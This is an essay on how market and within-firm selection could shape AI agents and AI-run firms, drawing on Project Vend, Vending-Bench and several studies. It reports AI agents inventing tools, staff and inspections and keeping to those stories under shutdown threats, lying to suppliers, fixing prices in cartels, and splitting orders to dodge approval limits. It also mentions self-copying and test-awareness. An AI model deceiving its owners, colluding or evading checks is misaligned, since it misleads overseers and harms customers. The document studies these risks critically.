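Whoever decides which AI systems get copied influences which traits spread, and biologists and philosophers disagree about how firmly people control this. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems whose parts and learning rules can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

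Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already argued in a paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, that people have domesticated AI much as they domesticated dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. But they argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems as long as people choose which ones to keep. In a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry adds that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

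Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls AI centrally. Even if a developer selects for docility, platforms may select for engagement and markets for speed over safety. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He thinks AI is less likely to converge on a single selfish type when so many people want different things from it.

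Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a letter to PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization. Boudry replied that breeders selected dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding their genes, and that a model gains nothing from deceiving people because its future copies don't depend on it. But he supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

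Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats control over reproduction as the test of domestication. By this test, the AI-run businesses described above are domesticated, since people started them, paid for them and could stop them. But an owner who copies a firm because it made money may see only its accounts, and so miss harmful behavior of the kind a dog breeder would notice, such as biting.

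Qwen's 50 invoices came to $12,350. If one recipient had paid even the smallest, for $49, Qwen would have had the highest revenue of the seven. An investor who then copied the top earner would have copied an agent that billed strangers for unrequested work. In such a market, whether an AI-run firm was copied would depend partly on how well it deceived people, so Boudry's point about individual models would not apply. Human control of copying would be a weak safeguard, because the human would only be following the market's result.

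Boudry's point about many breeders applies only partly to firms. Customers want different things, so AI-run firms would sell different products. But most firms have to cover their costs whatever they sell, and this could push them towards similar ways of covering them.

The worry about rare failures applies here because markets may reward a way of running firms before its failures occur. Suppose a profitable way of running a firm has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster. If 100 firms are run this way for a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that no disaster occurs, in which case investors will have seen only the profits.

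Other barriers would make it hard for AI-run firms to spread without people. Copying a model's files to another computer doesn't copy a firm, which also needs a bank account, suppliers and customers. In Bottleneck Labs' first trial, the agent couldn't pay by card because it couldn't obtain the security code. LinkedIn eventually banned all of HurumoAI's agents. Banks and platforms that demand proof of identity are part of the external selection regime, and they currently disadvantage firms without people.

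A company would come closer to an ecosystem scenario if its software used the company's earnings to found and fund other companies. The memberless LLC, if courts accept it, might make this legally possible. Rana and Singh would forbid AI agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. A similar rule for companies could require a person to approve each new company that software sets up, although an approval based only on the parent's profits would add little.

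## Conflicts of interest inside firms staffed by AI

A firm staffed entirely by copies of one AI model might avoid the agency costs that come from employees' private interests, since the copies would not seek raises or jobs for relatives. Dwarkesh Patel makes this claim in an essay on automated firms, which imagines copies of one AI chief executive replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing the code and answering customers' messages. Patel sees no principal-agent problem among such staff because they would all be working for the company's profit.

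Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an organization could keep copies of emulations, software that mimics particular human brains well enough to do their jobs, loyal to it. The organization would test copies of a worker in staged situations to learn its loyalties, and save the worker in a trustworthy and productive state. It would then make a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards, before its values could drift. The best performers would be the templates for the next generation. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, and expects competition to favour such groups. If copying drives pay down to the cost of computing, even a slightly more productive line of emulations can outbid the others for computers.

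The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that workers with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that values may change as each part of a large organization adapts to its own circumstances. Hanson also thought that relying on short-lived copies of a single version would hold back innovation, because the version that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. An ordering agent that has dealt with a flour mill for a month knows which of the mill's excuses to believe, and a fresh copy doesn't. But a firm that keeps the experienced agent also keeps any bad habits it has picked up.

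### Same model, different jobs

Copies can work against each other just because the firm has given them different targets. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in stock:

1. The stock agent orders three months' supply of a product that sometimes sells out.
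2. The cash agent delays the orders.
3. The stock agent marks every order "critical".
4. The cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits large orders into several of $9,999.

The retailer loses its bulk discounts and has too much stock at some times and too little at others, although both agents meet their targets. The retailer could tell both agents to pursue the firm's overall profit, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no owner can write down an objective completely. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, doesn't work on AI agents either.

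Experiments also suggest that a model behaves differently in a team than alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, in 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with behaviour guidelines. The teams met the business goals better but followed the guidelines less. This is only partly a conflict with the owner, who may be pleased with the results unless a regulator intervenes. The researchers chose tasks that bring out the tension between goals and guidelines, so the results don't show how often it arises in ordinary work.

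An agent may also pursue a score that nobody asked it to. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that values both the firm's expected profit and its score on an unauthorized task. The score rises with the logarithm of the resources the agent diverts, so each extra pound adds less to it. Suppose a pound spent on useful work earns £2 of profit, and the agent values the score, in pounds, at 1,000 times the natural logarithm of the amount diverted. It will divert £500, because beyond that another pound would add less than £2 to the value of its score. The owner loses £1,000 of profit, so checks that prevented the diversion would be worth up to £1,000.

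Something similar happened at one of the vending machines that Andon Labs runs with AI agents. After a customer asked the agent to rate customers' "trust" and "business" in every message, the agent seemed far more concerned with these ratings than with profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

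### Project Vend

The best-documented test of an AI manager supervising another AI agent is Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's offices in 2025. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesaler.

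Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and so sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. Customers talked it into discounts and free items. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to the blog post *AI Runs the Store*.

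Claudius gained nothing from these discounts. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. For the owner, the result was much the same as if a human shopkeeper had given discounts to friends.

In the second phase, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also got revised instructions, software for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing prices, information on what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic added two more agents. Clothius designed and sold branded merchandise, and Seymour Cash was the chief executive, whose job was to set targets for Claudius and approve its financial decisions.

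Anthropic's report on the second phase (2025) says that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved after the chief executive, Cash, arrived. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it.

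The business did improve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved despite its chief executive. It gives much of the credit to a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and to the tools that let it do so. Clothius also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, and customers had begun to tire of asking for them. Since several of these changes overlapped and there was no comparison shop, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

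Anthropic says Cash performed poorly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Suppose that a model wrongly accepts one bad request in ten. If a supervisor makes mistakes just as often, but independently, only one bad request in a hundred gets past both. If the supervisor makes exactly the same mistakes, it catches none of them, and one in ten still gets through. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

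The agents also encouraged each other. Claudius and Cash sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs reports that in its deployment with a chief executive and two operations agents, neither operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep the chief executive in months of work. This supports Patel's view that copies won't compete for power. But when a customer suggested selling gym memberships, an operations agent predicted more than $500 a month at no risk, and the chief executive responded by celebrating an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION". An owner who relies on one agent to check another needs them to disagree sometimes, and these agents rarely did.

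Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory.

### What the owner can't see

Patel's claim covers only conflicts among the staff. In the same essay, Patel predicts an "intensified" principal-agent problem between AI managers, who would know everything that happens in the company, and shareholders, who would know no more than they do now.

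Andon Labs' agents have given false accounts of their work. One, running on GPT-5, described a nonexistent tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When an Andon Labs employee doubted that the tool existed, the agent gave its name and a list of its inputs, and kept to its story even when he threatened to shut it down. An agent on a smaller model invented a four-person pricing team, and later a safety inspection with a date and findings. Andon Labs' staff knew these accounts were false because they had built the systems, but a shareholder asking the same questions would have had only the agents' detailed, plausible answers to judge by.

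In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found, an agent invented something to please a customer. Andon Labs warns that deception is hard to distinguish from error or forgetfulness; the owner is misinformed either way. Andon Labs uses other AI models to watch the agents, but the ones that watch in real time see only a few messages at once and often can't tell whether a statement is true.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and differing goals produce the same kind of loss among AI agents as among people. But owners of AI agents can repeat Shulman's staged tests as often as they like, which no employer could do with a human manager. If an agent would falsify a report in one case out of 200, a test on 1,000 copies has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one false report. The test works only if the staged situation is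 like the real one and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognizes a test.

### Harré's equation for mixed staff

Agents that serve the owner badly are a problem even if their number never changes. Selection inside the firm makes the problem worse if such agents gain work or influence. Harré extends the two-level Price equation to firms with both human and AI staff. In the notation used earlier, with *h* for humans and *a* for AI agents, the extended equation is:

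w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(wₕ, zₕ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, zₐ)] + E[Cov(wₕ, zₐ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, zₕ)]

Here z is a worker's performance rather than the earlier split into contributors and self-servers, and w is still the growth of the worker's influence. The first term measures selection between firms. The second is positive if better-performing people gain influence, and the third is positive if better-performing AI agents get more use. The fourth is positive if the people who gain influence work with the better agents. The fifth is positive if the agents that get more use work with the better people.

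For example, suppose three ordering agents save their firm £10, £6 and £2 on each order, and the firm gives more orders to agents that write cheerful reports. If the first agent's workload shrinks by 20 per cent, the second's stays the same and the third's grows by 20 per cent, the average saving per order drops from £6 to about £5.47. The third term measures this fall of about 53p.

The two terms that mix people and agents are harder to interpret. The original two-level equation is an identity, but the extended one is not. Suppose Ann and Ben both perform at 6, while Ann's AI agent scores 10 and Ben's scores 2. Ann's influence rises by 20 per cent, Ben's falls by 20 per cent, and the agents' workloads don't change. Average performance, weighted by influence, stays at 6. But the fourth term equals 0.8, because the person who gained influence has the better agent, so the equation wrongly predicts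 a rise. An exact version would instead need a term for the difference between people's average performance and agents' average performance, which matters when a firm moves work from people to agents. Harré's mixed terms are still useful for recording who gets the better agents.

To use the equation, a firm would need separate measures of influence and performance for every worker. Harré suggests measuring a person's influence by promotions, pay and budget authority, and an AI agent's by frequency of use, computing power and updates. Performance could mean output quality for people, and accuracy or speed for agents. The firm would also have to record which people work with which agents and how often. Harré leaves open how to measure the mixed terms with real data.

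Influence is probably easier to measure for AI agents than for people, because computers log their use. Performance is harder to measure, since an agent that closes complaints without resolving them would look fast. The firm also has to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may not preserve the agent, because its memories, context and resources may matter too. Weights also do nothing until someone runs them, so a firm should count the agents it runs and the budgets they control rather than the files it stores.

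### When selection inside the firm returns

Selection among AI workers would be weak if every agent started from the same saved state, kept nothing after its task and received a budget that didn't depend on its results, because there would be few lasting differences to select among. Selection played little part in Project Vend's losses or its recovery. No rival agent displaced Claudius when it lost money, and the shop improved because people changed its model, tools and instructions. Those changes count as transmission in the Price equation.

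Selection would return if agents kept different notes or prompts and the firm spread the ones that seemed to work. Suppose 100 ordering agents run on the same model, and ten have a note in memory advising them to split large orders to avoid the approval limit. Each of the ten finishes 20 per cent more orders than an agent without the note, but the firm loses a bulk discount on each order they split. Every week, the firm replaces each agent's notes with a copy of a colleague's, chosen with probability proportional to the number of orders the colleague finished. On average, about 41 agents will have the note after ten weeks and 81 after twenty. An inspector who examined the base model would find nothing wrong, because only the notes have changed.

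Head office can produce the same effect without any copying of notes by giving more computing power to the agents or departments that report the best results. Patel suggests that an automated firm might run "some kind of evolutionary process" on its departments in this way. Patel also expects the central AI to absorb what its copies learn and pass it on to new ones. This would spread useful knowledge about the flour mill, but also the order-splitting trick, unless somebody checked what the central AI absorbed.

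Shulman's fresh copies would give a firm a new start, much as a single founder cell does for a patch of cells. A firm staffed by AI could do this every Monday by resetting all 100 agents to the same approved notes. This would erase the order-splitting trick each week, along with anything useful the agents had learned since the last approval. But if the approved notes contained the trick, all 100 agents would have it at once.

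## What traits market selection would favour in AI-run firms

A firm can spread a bad habit among its AI staff by copying the notes of the agents that finish the most orders. A market can spread bad habits across many firms in the same way if owners close the firms that lose money and copy the profitable ones. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* to see which traits would spread. Large language models (LLMs) are the type of AI that runs agents such as Luna and Claudius.

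### Twenty agents, two markets

In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. A typical question was 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts, which began as reworded versions of one short instruction. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

The accuracy market fined an agent 500 units for each wrong answer. The token market ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step. In both markets, Pilgrim and colleagues removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To create a replacement, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

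This arrangement meets Lewontin's three conditions by design, because rewording supplies variation, copying supplies heredity and bankruptcy makes success unequal. The agents did not know the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market, just as Alchian's travellers could not plan to find petrol. To break even, an agent had to answer 80 per cent of questions correctly in the accuracy market, or use at most 100 tokens an answer in the token market.

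The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy fell to 10 per cent in the token market, even though that market neither rewarded nor penalised it. The surviving prompts there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions for step-by-step working and double-checking.

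The neutral control had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones, so any change had to come from chance or from the way Claude rewords prompts. Accuracy in the control rose from 37 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it may mean that Claude's rewordings tend to encourage longer working. Accuracy in the accuracy market rose by 57 points but finished only 27 points above the control, so selection probably did not cause the whole rise. Accuracy in the token market fell from 37 to 10 per cent and finished 57 points below the control, so selection there probably had a larger effect than the fall alone suggests. Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute the longer answers in the accuracy market to selection, because they were not clearly longer than the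 control's.

The token market also removed most of the variety. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, under unrealistically simple rules, that selection can work this way. They used one model and one kind of task, and chose some settings after a pilot. The agents never traded, talked or set prices, and no market priced both accuracy and tokens. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units a round. The market kept going because each replacement agent brought in another 1,000 units that had not come from customers. A real market would need investors willing to provide that money.

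### Traits tied to the one the market prices

Biologists call traits correlated when they change together under selection because they share a cause. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was similar in each market and in the control, so it came from the model. A language model that multiplies large numbers without a calculator is more accurate if it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens.

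The covariance form of Fisher's Principle gives the size of the effect. If a firm's relative fitness depends only on a trait *x*, apart from luck, the average of another trait *z* changes in one round by:

Δz̄ = b × Cov(x, z)

Here *b* is how much relative fitness changes for each extra unit of *x*. The market determines *b*, while the covariance depends on how firms work. If the covariance is zero, selection on *x* does not change *z*.

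In the three-firm example, the market selects on cost and *b* is −0.1. Suppose a person reads 50 per cent of customers' complaints at Firm A, 30 per cent at B and 10 per cent at C, and that this is one reason their costs differ. Customers do not know this. Weighted by market share, the proportion of complaints that a person reads falls from 36 to 34.8 per cent in one round and to about 23 per cent after ten, though no firm has changed its practice.

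Changing the technology can break such a link. An agent with a calculator could answer Pilgrim's questions correctly in very few tokens, and the token market would then be unlikely to remove accurate agents. Other links may be harder to foresee. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways, and research in which training for human approval made models flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

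### Learning to mislead

Competition can also change how a single agent behaves, without any agent failing or being copied. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose title refers to winning a competition by giving up good conduct, El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win the approval of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, each chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

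With the second method, Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of contests against those of its untrained version. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Human judges also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent and the trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests.

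The paper's headline figures pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these appear to come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points raised its misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures have a similar mismatch.

Winning and misleading did not always go together. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won barely more than half their contests. El and Zou's claim that competition erodes good conduct holds for most of their cases, but a firm would not necessarily gain customers by behaving worse.

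This process is learning, since training changes one model and no firm closes. Training keeps the winning pitch and discards the loser, which is a kind of selection, but the pitches compete inside one developer's training program. If a firm trained its sales agent this way, the change would count as transmission in the Price equation. Market selection would happen afterwards, if firms with the trained agent outgrew the others.

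*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 contracts, using agents that rewrite their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between them without seeing their real abilities, costs or timetables. A separate AI auditor saw everything and counted the false claims. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and revised its instructions.

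When GPT-5 had no guidance on honesty, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the revision, although its abilities had not changed. The share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. The other five models also won more and lied more. But DeepSeek's lying increased the most and its win rate the least. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better bidding rather than more deception. Permission to lie, without a revision, led to the same increase in GPT-5's falsehoods but raised its win rate by only 2 points.

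Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty. Gemini then won every contest, but the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40 per cent of its turns. The paper reports that it made more than five false claims a session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. Because Gemini still made so many false claims, its wins do not show that honesty pays, and the experiment cannot compare lying with telling the truth.

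Deceptive strategies transferred to new contracts more easily than honest ones. When Ying and colleagues tested strategies from one contract on nine others, Gemini and Qwen won all nine with deceptive strategies. Qwen won 67 per cent, presumably six out of nine, with an honesty-guided strategy. An honest bid is harder to reuse than a vague boast because it has to fit the particular job.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once most of a population uses it. Observing an agent revise its instructions once, with no population around it, cannot establish this. Clients also could not refuse to rehire a liar, because the study did not model long-term reputations.

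### Vending machines alone and in competition

Andon Labs tests whether models can run a business over longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, haggling with suppliers and handling refund requests. Each run starts with $500, and the model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

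Press reports have confused Claude Opus 5's solo score with its score against rivals. Its average of $11,182 comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where it ran a vending machine alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gave that figure as the result of a contest with two rivals, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributed it to a year of "competitive" operation. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 came second in the actual contest with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

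| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 (July 2026) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 (July 2026) |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September 2026) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September 2026) |

The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Arena balances from different months are not comparable, because the rivals changed. In both months, a model that earned more when it ran alone finished behind one that earned less alone. The margins were small, though, and Andon Labs gives a range of about $2,100 either side of Opus 5's average when it ran alone.

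Several models behaved badly in these tests. According to Claude World's unofficial summary of Andon Labs' post on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent avoided paying refunds and got a 40 per cent price cut from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer when it had been buying elsewhere. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

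Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a successor, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, though less often, and that Andon Labs found no other deception. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. When it refused to do something unethical, it mostly cited the risk of punishment. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that another successor, Claude Fable 5, partly returned to the earlier conduct. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

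### Whether deception paid

The lies had some direct benefits. A 40 per cent discount is valuable to any shop, and Opus 4.6 reported that avoiding refunds had saved it "hundreds of dollars" over the year. But it ended with about $8,000 on average, so the refund savings were probably less than an eighth of its profit.

Opus 4.8, which deceived less, also earned much less. The mistakes Andon Labs describes mostly suggest poor management. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine nearly empty and refused to lower its prices when sales stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Its honesty may have contributed to those higher prices, because earlier Claude models had used false claims to bargain.

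GPT-5.5 is the main evidence that honest agents can compete. In five Arena runs it never accepted an invitation to fix prices, and it finished ahead of Fable 5, the only model that started cartels. Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, said it also beat Opus 4.7 with "clean" tactics (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). The September games had no honest competitor for comparison. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four without colluding, but it kept goods it had not paid for, and both its rivals also deceived suppliers.

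Comparing different models can't settle whether lying raises profits, because a model that lies more may also be better at managing stock. Andon Labs could run the same model many times with and without an instruction never to deceive anyone. The result would still depend on the simulated suppliers, who may be easier to fool than real ones, and on the lack of lawsuits in the simulation.

Vending-Bench results indicate which models an owner might choose next time, and GPT-6 Sol had the highest final balances in September. The tests do not involve market selection, because nobody copies the winning firms or closes the losing ones.

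### Price collusion

AI agents can keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two AI sellers set prices for 300 rounds using one of two prompts. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other referred to undercutting and quantities sold. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge.

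In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had another AI model improve the strategic guidance shared by two AI sellers. The model rewrote the guidance after each of three rounds, using both sellers' records. Tian forbade it to use the guidance for passing secrets. The sellers' prices became steadier and their individual profits moved closer to monopoly levels, although total profit did not change significantly. The final guidance told sellers to keep a stable discount and avoid matching each other's prices, and it also worked in markets it had not been written for. As in El and Zou's training, one central process did the learning, and no seller failed.

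Whether a market would select for collusion depends on the unit of selection. In the earlier two-firm market, each firm earns £18 if both hold output down to 3 units. If one cheats and makes 4, it earns £20 and the other earns £15. Competition between the two firms therefore favours the one that cheats. In July's Arena contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, soon sold below it and won.

Suppose that both firms rent their pricing agent from one software company. Together they earn £36 if the agent restrains them both, £35 if one firm cheats and £32 if both do. If firms choose software by how much its users earn, the restrained agent will spread to other pairs, even though each firm would gain by cheating. Tian's shared guidance resembles this arrangement, which many AI-run firms might adopt just by buying the same product.

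Owners can apparently prevent collusion by simply telling their AI agents to avoid it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that this instruction, with no explanation of how to follow it, brought prices down almost to the cost of production. But a firm that gives this instruction would earn less than one that colluded successfully. If nobody punishes collusion, owners who copy the most profitable prompts will tend to copy those without the instruction.

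### Selfish firms and firms that need fewer people

Dan Hendrycks predicted in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AI agents. He meant agents that advance their own spread at people's expense, for example through deception or by gaining power, whether or not they have selfish motives. The agents in the token market fit part of this description, since they took payment for useless answers, but none pursued anything for itself. The same founding prompts also produced reliable workers in the accuracy market. I think this counts against his prediction as a general claim, though it remains reasonable for markets where exploiting customers is profitable and hard to detect.

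Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject Hendrycks's emphasis in the title of their 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The token market is at least consistent with their claim, because accuracy collapsed there as a by-product of saving tokens. If the danger comes from such by-products, checking each agent for selfish motives will not be enough.

Market selection could also favour firms that depend less on people, because a firm that spends less on wages for the same product can grow faster without misleading anyone. This could contribute to the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human workers and citizens. As AI takes over this work, people could lose influence step by step, without any AI system seizing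 power.

I think this prediction is stronger than the one about selfishness because it depends only on a price that already exists. The complaints example shows how market selection could also remove human oversight that nobody meant to remove. However, a market can favour firms that employ people if customers will pay more for human service or the law requires a person to approve certain decisions.

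### What buyers, courts and insurers can check

The opposite prediction is that markets will favour reliable AI-run firms, because customers leave sellers who let them down, courts award damages and insurers charge careless firms more. In the accuracy market, a fine for every mistake raised accuracy to 94 per cent, which supports this view. But every mistake in that market was detected, and real buyers can rarely detect them all.

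Pilgrim's results allow a rough calculation of when extra checking is worth its cost. Compare a quick agent that uses 160 tokens an answer and gets 10 per cent right with a careful one that uses 443 and gets 94 per cent right. Suppose each token costs 1 unit and both agents charge the same price, high enough to keep either in business. The careful agent spends 283 units more on each answer and makes 84 fewer errors per hundred answers, so it earns more than the quick one only if an error costs its seller more than about 337 units on average (283 divided by 0.84).

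With a fine of 500 units, buyers would have to catch about two errors in three to stop the market from favouring the agent that is usually wrong. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to be about 3,370 units. Below these levels, that agent still has the advantage, even though some mistakes are punished.

Limited liability makes large fines less effective. Suppose the fine is 5,000 and buyers catch one error in ten, so an error should cost 500 on average. If each firm has only 1,000 units, it can pay no more than that, so an error costs it 100 on average. The quick firm then still does better, if we ignore the future profit it loses by closing. AI-run firms may often have too little money to pay such fines, because an online business can start with very little.

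Compulsory insurance could make firms bear the full cost again. To cover its expected payments, an insurer would charge the careful firm 30 units an answer and the quick firm 450, which would put the careful firm ahead by 137. But this works only if the insurer can tell the firms apart. If it charged both the average premium of 240, the quick firm would keep its advantage of 283. An insurer could test a firm repeatedly before setting its premium, as an AI agent's owner can test the agent, though the firm might change its prompt afterwards.

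Repeat business also rewards reliability if customers discover mistakes in time to go elsewhere. A café notices a wrong bread order the next morning, but someone who buys pension advice may not learn for twenty years that it was bad. Selection would therefore make AI-run firms more reliable in some industries than in others, even if they all used the same base model.

If courts and shopping sites punish only claims that they can disprove, firms that copy their best-selling pitches will probably end up with pitches that are vaguer but no more honest. In one of El and Zou's examples, neither the product description for a watch case nor the untrained model's pitch mentioned the case's material. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after the other it claimed that the case was silicone. A buyer can check whether the case is silicone, but would struggle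 to prove that the materials were not of high quality.
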